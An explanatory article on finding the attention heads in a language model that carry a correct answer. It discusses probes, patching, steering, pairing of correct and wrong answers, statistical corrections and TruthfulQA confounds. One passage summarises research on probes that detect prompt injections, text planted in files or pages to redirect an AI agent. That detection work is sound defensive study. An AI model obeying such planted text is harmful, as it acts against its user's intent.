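# Finding the attention heads that carry an answer by comparing correct and incorrect responses

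## Attention heads and the ways to examine them

An attention head is a small computing unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A model contains hundreds or thousands of these heads. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, often want to know which heads matter for a particular answer. For example, a model given the text "The capital of Australia is" may score "Canberra" higher than "Sydney", although both are Australian cities and fit the sentence grammatically. Researchers would then look for the components of the model that cause this difference.

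One way to look for the attention heads that carry an answer is to run the model on the correct answer and on a very similar wrong one, and compare what each head produces. What we can learn from this comparison depends on what a head computes and what the usual tools measure.

### What one head computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers then updates. This running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any point as the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it, and much later work has adopted this description. An addition stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it.

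Each layer adds to the stream twice. First, its attention heads, which run in parallel, bring in information from other positions. Then its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block of simple non-linear units) processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions, so at the end of "The capital of Australia is", where the stream starts from the token "is", any information about "Australia" must come through a head.

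Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe how a head computes its output. The head multiplies the stream at the current position by a learned matrix to get a query vector. It multiplies the stream at the current position and each earlier one by two other matrices to get a key vector and a value vector for each position. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives one score per position. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The head output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. If "Australia" has a weight of 0.8, the head output consists mostly of the value vector for "Australia". A last matrix, the output projection, converts the head output to the size of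 the stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream.

For one token position, the whole update is:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \left(W_O^{l,1}\, a_l^1 + \dots + W_O^{l,H}\, a_l^H\right) + \mathrm{mlp}_l$$

Here $l$ numbers the layers and $h$ numbers the $H$ heads within each layer. The vector $x_l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, and $x_{l+1}$ is the stream as it leaves. The vector $a_l^h$ is the output of head $h$, and $W_O^{l,h}$ is that head's part of the output projection. The vector $\mathrm{mlp}_l$ is the contribution of the MLP layer, whose input is the stream after the heads have added to it. LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads. Its stream has 4,096 numbers per position and each head output has 128, so each $W_O^{l,h}$ is a 4,096 × 128 matrix. The equation leaves out normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block.

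Since the equation adds up the heads of a layer, a researcher can remove or change one head's term and leave the others as they were. The point of measurement matters because each head has its own small vector before the output projection, while afterward its contribution is one term in a sum that all the heads share. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, record and edit the vector $a_l^h$, before the projection. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) also describes their method as measuring there.

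To produce a next token, the model takes the final stream at the last position and forms its dot product with a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary, the unembedding vector. The result is the token's score, or logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "Canberra" is 2 higher than that of "Sydney", the model gives "Canberra" about 7.4 times the probability. (This assumes that each name is a single token. Where a model splits the names, the comparison applies to their first pieces.)

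### Tools for examining a head

Linear probes test what a simple classifier can decode from a head's output. The researcher runs the model on many texts that each contain a question and an answer, records the head's output $a_l^h$ at the last token, and labels it by whether the answer is correct. The classifier learns a vector $\theta$ and estimates the probability that the answer is correct as $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot a_l^h)$. Li and colleagues trained one probe for every head in every layer on four fifths of their texts and measured its accuracy on the rest. If accuracy on held-out texts is well above chance, correctness is decodable from that head. However, a probe may learn the task itself instead of finding information already in the head's output. As a check, Ferrando and colleagues mention control tasks, which measure how well the same kind of probe does on randomised data.

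A simpler way to get a direction is to average. One takes the mean head output over the correct cases and subtracts the mean over the incorrect ones:

$$d_l^h = \mathrm{mean}(a_l^h \mid \text{correct}) - \mathrm{mean}(a_l^h \mid \text{incorrect})$$

Either this difference-of-means vector or the probe's vector $\theta$ could serve as the head's correctness direction, but the two may differ. A probe is trained to separate the two groups as well as possible, so it may give weight to a number whose average is the same in both groups if that number helps cancel noise in another. The difference of means gives such a number no weight.

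Direct logit attribution leaves the labels aside and measures what a head adds to the score of one token over another. With $u$ for an unembedding vector, the contribution of a head to the preference for "Canberra" is:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_l^h = (u_{\text{Canberra}} - u_{\text{Sydney}}) \cdot W_O^{l,h}\, a_l^h$$

A positive value means that the head raises "Canberra" more than "Sydney". A head that raises both equally gets zero, however large its output. Because the head's output is a weighted sum over positions, one can also split the value by position. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does this to find how much of a logit comes from each part of the prompt.

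The formula counts only the direct path from the head to the output, so a head in an early layer that works by changing what later layers do may score near zero. It also treats the final normalisation as a fixed scale, although removing a head would change that scale. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error this causes in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. For the logit of the correct next token, direct logit attribution missed a head's true direct effect by about 49% on average. The error fell to zero in a version they had retrained to work without normalisation. The study covers one small model and the score of a single token, and the error for a difference between two tokens may not be the same.

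Ablation means removing a head's contribution and measuring how the output changes. Zero ablation sets $a_l^h$ to zero, while mean ablation sets it to the head's average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for a head. Some heads add nearly the same vector whatever the input, and later layers may depend on that constant. Zero ablation removes it along with the information about the question, whereas mean ablation keeps it. With either method, the computation required grows with the model. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that testing heads one at a time takes one evaluation for each head in each layer, or 1,024 passes through the test set for LLaMA-7B.

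Activation patching replaces a head's output in one run with its output from another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the outputs of its components, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's output with the saved version, and looks at the logits of "Rome" and "Paris". If the logit of "Paris" rises, that component handles something that differs between the two prompts, though not necessarily the location. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out components that track the language.

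The direction of the patch also matters. The clean prompt leads to the desired answer, and the corrupted prompt does not. Patching a head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the answer. Patching a corrupted output into the clean run tests whether the clean output was necessary. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, corrupting one leaves the answer unchanged, so the necessity test misses both, but restoring either one brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads together, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not repair it, so the sufficiency test misses both.

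Researchers use the terms "ablation" and "patching" differently. In *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) separate ablation from patching because ablation removes a component, while Heimersheim and Nanda count zero and mean ablation as patching techniques.

Steering adds a chosen vector to a component while the model generates text. In the version that Li and colleagues use for heads, the output $a_l^h$ becomes

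$$a_l^h + \alpha\, \sigma_l^h\, \theta_l^h$$

where $\theta_l^h$ is the chosen direction (from a probe or from a difference of means), $\sigma_l^h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and $\alpha$ is a number that sets the strength. They repeat the addition for every new token and leave the heads they have not selected unchanged. The edit is simple, but its consequences are not. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why: the added vector enters the stream as a plain sum, but the MLP layers and normalisations after it respond non-linearly, so nothing in the architecture guarantees a proportional change in the output. Whether steering works is therefore a matter for experiment.

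### Difference, use and explanation

These tools support claims of different strength. The weakest is that a head's output differs between correct and incorrect answers. A stronger claim is that the model uses that difference to produce its answer. The strongest is that the head explains the behaviour, for example that it is the reason the model ranks "Canberra" above "Sydney". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates observed associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactual statements about a single case. It gives the example of a model refusing a harmful request. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. A successful intervention shows that changing the layer changes refusal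 under the tested conditions, but this may not be how the model normally refuses.

A difference between correct and incorrect cases is easy to find, but it can have many causes. "Sydney" is probably more common than "Canberra" in training text. If the wrong answers in a dataset are usually the more famous names, a head whose output varies with word frequency will separate them from the correct ones, and a probe on that head will score well even if its output contains no information about capitals. Heads also move information that other components have produced. An MLP layer may have added facts about the capital to the residual stream at "Australia" before any head carried them to the end of the sentence. A probe can then decode the answer from a head that had no part in retrieving it.

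Experiments have shown that models leave some decodable information unused. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that process bracket sequences, where the correct mechanism is known. Probes could recover nesting depth, a distance, and the top of the stack, which is the last bracket still open. Removing the probe directions for depth and distance from the residual stream had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the attention link to the top of the stack destroyed it. The effect sizes are not strictly comparable because the interventions differ in kind, but the near-zero result for depth and distance is itself evidence that the model makes little use of those directions.

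Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a full language model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They then split its residual stream at one layer into 16,384 learned features and ranked these by how closely they aligned with a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The experiment shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses, even when the probe is accurate. It tested features of the residual stream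 rather than heads, so it does not give an error rate for head searches.

A model can also use information that a probe recovers only weakly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions could change the predicted count, even though a probe could recover the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, the count was easy to decode from those positions, but replacing the vectors had little effect. A search that relies only on probes can therefore select heads that the model does not use and miss heads that it does.

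A clear effect on the output is not enough to explain how a model produces an answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone in a corrupted run brings the answer back, but restoring the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Someone who ran only that test would conclude that the neuron was responsible for the whole behaviour. The opposite test, which corrupts one part of a clean run at a time, identifies the head as well. Backup heads add a further difficulty in real models, because they take over part of the work when a researcher removes the head that normally does it.

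For these reasons, Joshi and colleagues treat necessity and uniqueness as claims that each need their own evidence, beyond evidence that an intervention changes the output. They also compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for each, and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this mainly to the field's still unsettled vocabulary. For example, "encodes" may mean that a probe succeeded or that the model depends on the information.

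## Pairing correct answers with similar wrong ones

Comparing correct and incorrect answers reveals more when the wrong answers are similar to the correct ones. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the wrong answer is "purple". Nearly every head will produce a different output for "purple" than for "Canberra", because the two words have almost nothing in common. If the wrong answer is "Sydney", there are fewer differences, and a head whose output still differs is a better candidate for carrying the answer. Nearest-neighbour pairing therefore matches each correct response with the most similar incorrect response to the same question.

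The design combines standard tools, but there appear to be no published results on how well it ranks heads. *Decoding Probing* (2024) examined single heads using minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) is closer to this design. It studies a model that assigns codes to written notes, and ranks heads by their importance at the character where the correct code first differs from a similar wrong one. One head that stood out for these close decisions put 0.33 of its attention on earlier mentions of the wrong code, compared with 0.02 for randomly chosen heads. The study did not intervene on attention, so the figure is only descriptive. It does suggest that a head can matter to a close decision because it handles the wrong answer, so a head that separates the pair need not hold the correct one.

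### The procedure and the paired score

The search has six steps:

1. Collect several responses to each question and grade them as correct or incorrect.
2. Choose a measure of how similar two responses are.
3. For each correct response, take the most similar incorrect response to the same question.
4. Run the model on the question followed by the correct response, and again on the question followed by the incorrect one.
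5. Record the output of every head at the same point in both runs.
6. Divide the questions into a training set and a held-out set. For each head, learn a direction $w$ from the training pairs and score it on the held-out pairs.

The measurement in step 5 must not come before the first token that differs between the two responses. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so every head output is identical in the two runs until that point. Measuring on the answer itself is also a problem, because the head then starts from the token "Canberra" in one run and "Sydney" in the other. A simple solution is to end both responses with the same token, such as a full stop, and measure there.

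The score of a head is the share of held-out pairs in which the correct response lies further along $w$ than the incorrect one:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,w \cdot (a_i^+ - a_i^-) > 0\,\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of held-out pairs, $a_i^+$ is the head's output for the correct response in pair $i$, and $a_i^-$ is its output for the incorrect one. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A head whose output has no relation to correctness scores about 50%.

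Subtracting within a pair removes whatever the question contributes equally to both outputs. Suppose that $w \cdot a$ is 5.2 for the correct answer and 4.9 for the wrong answer to one question, and 1.1 and 0.7 for another. No single threshold separates both correct answers from both wrong ones, so an ordinary classifier gets at most three of the four right. The paired score is 100%, because the correct answer is higher each time. AUROC, a common measure of probe performance, also compares answers across questions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, from any question, and chance is 0.5.

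One way to learn $w$ is to average $a^+ - a^-$ over the training pairs. If each correct and incorrect response appears in exactly one pair, this average equals the difference of means, so pairing changes the direction only through the choice of wrong answers. The other way is to train a logistic regression on the differences. It should have no constant term, because every difference is a correct response's activation minus an incorrect one's, and a constant alone could fit them all.

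The same runs can be used for every head, so 1,000 pairs require only 2,000 runs however many heads the model has, while ablation requires a separate pass for each head.

### Choosing the nearest wrong answer

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It suits long responses, such as a worked solution and a copy of it with one wrong digit, but it can mislead for short answers. Turning "Canberra" into "Sydney" takes seven single-letter edits, while turning it into "Cannes" takes four, so the French town counts as the closer wrong answer. Counting whole words does not help, since either name is one substitution away.

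Embedding distance compares vectors from a sentence encoder, a model trained to place related texts close together. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) uses the same question about Australia and predicts that such encoders will barely distinguish "Sydney" from "Canberra" as answers, because their training rewards similar use and topic regardless of truth. This would be a weakness in a lie detector, but it is useful for pairing, where the wrong answer should match the correct one in everything except truth.

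The closest wrong number is not always the best match for a correct arithmetic answer, although numerical distance is the obvious way to choose one. The product of 17 and 24 is 408, and the nearest wrong answers are 407 and 409. Both are odd, so a head that detects only whether a number is even would separate them from 408. It would not separate 398 or 418 from 408, because they are further away but have the same last digit.

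The choice of wrong answer also determines which part of a fact the search can find. Suppose Canberra is paired with "Paris", drawn at random from the answers to other questions. Both cities are capitals, so a head that registers a connection with Australia will separate them, but a head that registers only whether a city is a capital will not. The reverse is true for "Sydney", because both cities are Australian but only Canberra is the capital. A search with random wrong answers would tend to pick heads that carry the general subject of the question, while a search with the nearest wrong answers would favour heads that carry the finer distinction. It makes sense to run both if the aim is to find every head involved in the answer.

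### Word identity and counterbalancing

Even if a correct and an incorrect response differ only in the words "Canberra" and "Sydney", a probe can tell them apart by the word itself, without any information about capitals. The same is true of many pairs if they all contrast a capital with a more famous city, because the probe can use how famous each city is.

Counterbalancing fixes this by adding a question for which the same two words swap roles.

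| Start of the sentence | Ending in "Canberra" | Ending in "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | Correct | Incorrect |
| The largest city in Australia is | Incorrect | Correct |

Suppose a head's output is the sum of one vector that depends only on the question and another that depends only on the answer word. Subtracting the incorrect answer's output from the correct answer's output cancels the question vector within each pair. For the question about the capital, this leaves the vector for "Canberra" minus the vector for "Sydney". For the question about the largest city, it leaves the negative of that difference. Any direction $w$ that ranks one pair correctly must rank the other incorrectly, so the head cannot score above 50% on the two together. A head can score higher only if its output depends on the combination of question and answer.

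This rules out word identity and fame, but a head could still score well by responding to which words usually occur together. "Capital" and "Canberra" probably appear together often in training text, as do "largest city" and "Sydney". Negated sentences can test for this, because adding "not" to "The capital of Australia is Sydney" makes the statement true without changing the association between "capital" and "Sydney".

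In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) measured how much such matching changes a probe. A prompt injection is text planted in an email, file or web page that tells an AI agent to do something its user did not request. Probes for injections usually learn from conversations that contain an attack, with the moments before and after the injection as negative examples. A probe trained this way can rely on position in the conversation or text length. Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of matched negatives. "Clean twins" are the same moment of the same task without the injection, and "look-alikes" have the formatting of an attack but harmless content. They also added attacks without the formatting as positive examples. The table shows the median share of cases, over six open models, that the same type of classifier flagged after training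 on each set of data.

| Test case | Standard data | With matched data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twins, familiar applications | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alikes, familiar applications | 95% | 11% |
| Plain-text attacks, familiar applications | 97% | 96% |
| Clean twins, new applications | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes, new applications | 81% | 10% |
| Plain-text attacks, new applications | 89% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the better data removed most false alarms with almost no drawback, but in new ones the classifier also missed many more plain-text attacks. When the researchers added only clean twins, the classifier still flagged 89% of look-alikes. When they added only look-alikes, it flagged 12% of look-alikes but still flagged 37% of clean twins. Each control mainly removed the shortcut it matched. The experiment used probes on whole layers, but the problem is the same for heads, so answer pairs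 have to match on every property that the probe should ignore.

### Mislabelled paraphrases and the source of wrong answers

Nearest-neighbour pairing is unusually sensitive to grading errors. If the reference answer is "Canberra", an automatic grader may mark "Canberra, ACT" or "It's Canberra" as incorrect. These mislabelled paraphrases are more similar to the correct answer than any wrong answer is, so the search for the nearest incorrect response will select one of them.

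A small error rate can therefore spoil many pairs. Suppose a model answers each question 20 times, 12 of the answers are correct, and the grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers. About 22% of questions will then have at least one mislabelled paraphrase, and nearly all of those will yield a bad pair, in which both responses are correct. Choosing the incorrect response at random would give a bad pair only about 2% of the time. A head orders the responses in a bad pair no better than chance, so a head with a true score of 80% would appear to score about 74%. Checking the selected pairs by hand, or with a second grader that looks for equivalent meanings, takes much less work than regrading every response. Requiring a minimum distance between the paired responses would also exclude paraphrases, but it would exclude the closest genuine errors too.

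The source of the wrong answers matters too. Many datasets get them by asking a language model to write something false but plausible. Marín argues that such text carries traces of the instruction, and compared it with errors that a person makes naturally. A non-expert answered 212 questions from memory, and Marín kept the lengths of true and false answers within 20% of each other. A language model wrote false answers to the same questions, and a third set, written by ChatGPT, came from the HaluEval benchmark. Marín then measured how often a sentence encoder placed the correct answer closer to the question than the false one. Across four encoders, the correct answer was closer in 88% to 97% of HaluEval pairs but only 69% to 78% of pairs with human errors.

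Marín takes the gap as evidence that detectors pick up traces of prompted fabrication. But the model-written answers to the same 212 questions gave 73% to 76%, about the same as the human ones, so machine authorship alone does not explain the HaluEval result. Length probably explains much of it, since *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that false answers in HaluEval's question-answering set average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. The comparison between people and models is tentative because one person wrote all the human errors.

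A third option is to sample both responses from the model under study. This removes differences in authorship, and the errors are ones the model makes itself. However, this method excludes questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because they don't yield both a correct and an incorrect response.

### Surface cues in TruthfulQA

Much of the work on finding truth-related heads, including *Inference-Time Intervention*, uses TruthfulQA, so its construction affects many published results. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Lin and colleagues tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. Each question has several true and several false reference answers. An outside validator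 who saw one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions disagreed with the label on 7%, although Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the validator's own mistakes.

This design is useful for testing whether models repeat misconceptions, but it complicates a search for heads. The false answers are deliberately common beliefs, so a head that responds to how familiar a claim is could separate them from the true ones. The benchmark also counts noncommittal replies such as "No comment" as truthful, so a probe could use noncommittal wording as another cue.

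The original multiple-choice version had more obvious flaws. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, described a simple decision tree that could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that has one correct and one incorrect answer per question. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), Evans, Chua and Lin explain that they chose the incorrect answers by hand and kept them similar to the correct ones in format and length where possible. This is close to nearest-neighbour pairing, with human judgement as the similarity measure.

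Surface differences remain even in that version. Namjoo and colleagues trained a logistic regression on six features of the answer text: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it has, how much hedging it contains, its word count, its average token length and the variety of its vocabulary. The classifier was not given the question, but it still labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715.

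Studies differ on which cues matter most. Marín obtained a similar AUROC of 0.731 from a logistic regression on sentence embeddings, and attributed it to true answers being longer and more hedged. This is plausible, but Marín did not test it by removing those features. Namjoo and colleagues removed features one at a time and found that negation carries most of the signal. Accuracy fell to 62.5% without the negation count, but was still 68.0% without hedging and 68.4% without word count. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Some of this difference is legitimate, because "no" is often the right answer to a question about a misconception. But a head that responds to "no" will appear to carry information about truth on this dataset even if it does not on others.

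Classifiers trained on the internal vectors of language models also pick up these cues. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the negation, hedging and length typical of true ones, and then checked the pairs themselves. A classifier trained on Llama-3.2-3B's vectors for the full TruthfulQA chose the true answer in only 26.7% of these pairs, well below chance. When trained on a cleaned subset of 476 pairs, without those that most reinforced the surface cues, it chose correctly in 45.0%, still below chance. On pairs written without regard to these cues, it scored 63.4% after training on the full set and 61.1% after training on the cleaned one. Cleaning the training data significantly improved the results of five of the nine types of classifier on the 131 new pairs.

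The six-feature classifier is a useful baseline for a head search. Its accuracy on the same held-out pairs shows how high a head can score through style alone. Reversed pairs are a stronger test, because a head that relies on style will score below 50% on them.

### Recognition, production and question difficulty

The procedure so far gives the model a finished answer and then measures the heads. It therefore tests recognition, or whether the model's internal state distinguishes a correct answer it has just processed from an incorrect one. Producing an answer from the question alone is a separate task. A head that helps check a supplied answer may play no part in retrieving one, just as a person may recognise the name "Canberra" without being able to recall it.

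To study production, researchers can measure heads before the model writes anything. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) does this at the last token of the prompt. Correct and incorrect answers to the same question can't be usefully paired at that point. If a model answers a question ten times with random sampling and gets six right, its head outputs at the end of the prompt are the same all ten times, so the difference $a^+ - a^-$ is zero. The randomness enters only when the model chooses the next token.

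Correct and incorrect cases must then come from different questions, so difficulty becomes a confound. The questions a model answers correctly tend to be easier, and they may also be shorter, involve fewer steps or concern better-known subjects. A head whose output varies with any of these properties will separate correct from incorrect cases even if it carries no information about the answer. This is a serious problem for finding where the answer is, though not for predicting whether the model will be right, since difficulty is a good predictor of that.

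Researchers can reduce the confound by matching questions on length, topic and number of steps, or by comparing each head with a classifier that is given only those properties. They can also find questions that the model answers correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another with the same meaning. The two versions are equally difficult in substance, but researchers then need to counterbalance the differences in wording.

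Measuring during generation makes it possible again to compare correct and incorrect responses to the same question. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) averages each head's outputs over the incorrect reasoning traces for a problem and subtracts the average over the correct traces for the same problem. This cancels what the problem contributes equally to both averages. Incorrect traces may also be longer or more repetitive, and subtraction does not remove these differences, so the paper's conclusion that only the signal specific to errors remains is too strong.

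The timing of a measurement affects what a probe detects. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a small model on an arithmetic game in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. Early in the solution, probes on the model's heads and other components predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The pattern was almost the same when solutions with more than eight backtracking steps were excluded, so the longest searches do not explain it. But most of the solution is already in the text by the end, so a late measurement is closer to recognition than to production. An early measurement is closer to production but more exposed to differences in difficulty.

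### Keeping related examples together

A held-out score is unreliable if the training data contain near-copies of the test examples. These near-copies can inflate the score, and with pairs of correct and wrong answers they can also push it far below chance.

In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a probe on NQ-Swap, a dataset that pairs each question with two passages, one containing the original answer and the other a substitute. The probe used the model's activations to distinguish the two versions. Its held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 when Yen assigned versions to training and test data at random, and 0.56 when both versions of each example stayed on the same side of the split. In the random split, many test items had a near-identical version in the training data with the opposite label, so a probe that had fitted that version mislabeled the test item.

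The experiment used whole layers, but the same mechanism applies to heads. It also means that leakage can distort a probe's score in two directions. Many of TruthfulQA's reference answers are paraphrases of one another. If an ordinary probe treats each answer as a separate example, a paraphrase with the same label in the training data will raise its score, while a similar answer with the opposite label will lower it. The score may look reasonable only because the two errors partly cancel.

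Scoring whole pairs keeps the two responses together, but related pairs can still be divided between the training and test sets. All pairs from one question should go in the same set, and so should counterbalanced questions. If the question about Australia's capital is in the training set and the one about its largest city is in the test set, a probe that uses word identity will learn to prefer "Canberra" and then get the test pair wrong. With both questions in the same set, such a probe scores 50% on them, which is the right score for a probe that doesn't detect correctness.

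### Choosing the best of a thousand heads

Even with clean pairs, some heads will score well by chance because the search tests so many. With 200 held-out pairs, a head that carries no information gets 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. A score of about 61%, a little more than three standard deviations above average, would be unusual for one such head, but the best of 1,024 independent ones will typically reach it. A test that passes 5% of uninformative heads would select about 51 of the 1,024.

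The heads of a real model are not independent, since they all take their input from a shared residual stream. This usually lowers the best score expected by chance somewhat, but does not remove the problem. More data lowers that score considerably, to about 54% for 1,024 independent heads tested on 2,000 held-out pairs.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the probability of any false discovery below 5% means testing each head at a level of 0.05/1,024. With 200 pairs, a head needs a score of about 64% to pass. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It tests the strongest result at 0.05/1,024, the next at 0.05/1,023, and so on until a result fails.

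A permutation test accounts for the similarity between heads. The researcher randomly swaps the labels "correct" and "incorrect" within some of the held-out pairs, makes the same swaps for every head, and records the best score of any head. Repeating this a thousand times shows how high the best score gets by chance, and a head that carries the answer should score above 95% of these results. The researcher should swap labels together for counterbalanced pairs and other pairs from the same group.

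Controlling the false discovery rate may be enough to produce a shortlist for further study. It limits the expected share of false positives among the selected heads. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used this approach to find heads that attend to a word that clarifies an ambiguous one. It ran a paired test for every head at every training checkpoint, corrected the results across all these tests, and found 11 such heads in the larger of its two models. The tests used attention weights but would work equally well with differences in head output along a fixed direction.

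None of these corrections removes a confound. A permutation test shows that an association between labels and outputs is unlikely to be chance, but the association may come from length or negation. Yen illustrates this by comparing a trained probe with random directions at layer 19 of the model. The probe separated two groups of statements with an AUROC of 0.91, but the top 2.5% of random directions scored at least 0.92. Yen suggests, but did not confirm, that the groups differed along directions in which the activations vary strongly. A head search can include the same check by scoring many random directions for each head. If random directions often order the pairs nearly as well as the trained direction, or nearly as consistently in reverse, the two sets of responses probably differ in some broad way.

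The selected heads should also be tested on fresh data, because their high scores are likely to be partly luck. In *Truth Neurons* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues looked for individual neurons related to truthfulness. They used half of their data to select neurons and the other half for statistical tests, with a Bonferroni correction. This avoids using the same examples twice, but they also adjusted a selection threshold for each model until suppressing the neurons noticeably reduced performance, so the size of that reduction is not fully independent of the selection.

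Splitting the questions into three parts works well for heads. With 1,000 questions and one pair from each, 600 could be used to learn the directions, 200 to choose ten heads, and 200 to test those heads. The final test then involves ten comparisons instead of 1,024, so the Bonferroni threshold falls from about 64% to about 60%.

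## The case for finding answer-carrying heads with probes

A probe search gives every head in a model a score, and the scores usually turn out very uneven. Most heads separate correct from incorrect answers little better than chance, while a few do it well even on questions outside the training data. The case for probes rests on this unevenness. If only a few heads pass on information about correctness, although all the heads in a layer receive the same input, training has probably shaped them to do so. And a head whose output contains nothing about correctness can't supply it to the rest of the model, so it seems safe to set the low scorers aside. (Strictly, this assumes that the probe would have found the information, and a linear probe can miss information stored in a non-linear form.)

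The argument is only that the high-scoring heads are the natural place to look first and that finding them takes little compute. It holds even if a high score proves nothing about how the model works. Researchers can test two predictions that follow from it: changing the selected heads should change the model's answers, and the same heads should score well on other sets of questions.

### Inference-Time Intervention

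The approach comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li et al., 2023). It was motivated by the finding that, on TruthfulQA, probes on LLaMA-7B's internal vectors were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's written answers. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the model contained information about the right answer that did not reach its output.

They turned the benchmark's reference answers into 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs and trained one probe per head on four fifths of them. In each layer, the probes on many heads did no better than chance. The probe on the best head, the 18th in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy, and most of the high-scoring heads were in the early and middle layers.

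Luck cannot explain a score that high, because with about 1,180 validation pairs, the best of 1,024 uninformative heads would typically score only about five points above its baseline. That baseline is about 56%, rather than the 50% the paper uses, because the dataset has more false answers than true ones and a probe could get that score by always choosing "false". Stylistic cues in TruthfulQA may account for part of the remaining margin. The paper also describes a random split of the pairs, so paraphrases may have landed in both the training and validation sets and distorted the scores. For the steering experiments, Li and colleagues sampled whole questions instead of individual pairs.

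Another result suggests that a single head can hold most of the information a probe can find. Li and colleagues trained one probe on the joined outputs of all the heads, and it reached 84.4% accuracy, only 1.1 points more than the probe on the best single head. The joined vector has 131,072 numbers, compared with 128 for one head. A probe with that many inputs and fewer than 5,000 training pairs can easily overfit, so the comparison may understate what the heads contain together, although rescaling or compressing the inputs made little difference. The result is also compatible with many heads carrying copies of the same information.

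To steer the model, Li and colleagues ranked the heads by validation accuracy and edited the top 48, less than 5% of the total. Each selected head received the addition $\alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h$ described earlier. They settled on $\alpha = 15$ after trying a range of values, which means a shift of 15 standard deviations, far beyond the head's usual variation in that direction. Because the shift is the same for every token and every question, the edits in a layer add up to one constant vector:

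$$b_l = \alpha \sum_{h \in S_l} W_O^{l,h}\, \sigma_l^h\, \theta_l^h$$

Here $S_l$ is the set of selected heads in layer $l$. A constant vector contains no information about any particular question, so it cannot supply missing facts. If the answers improve, the edit must have made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

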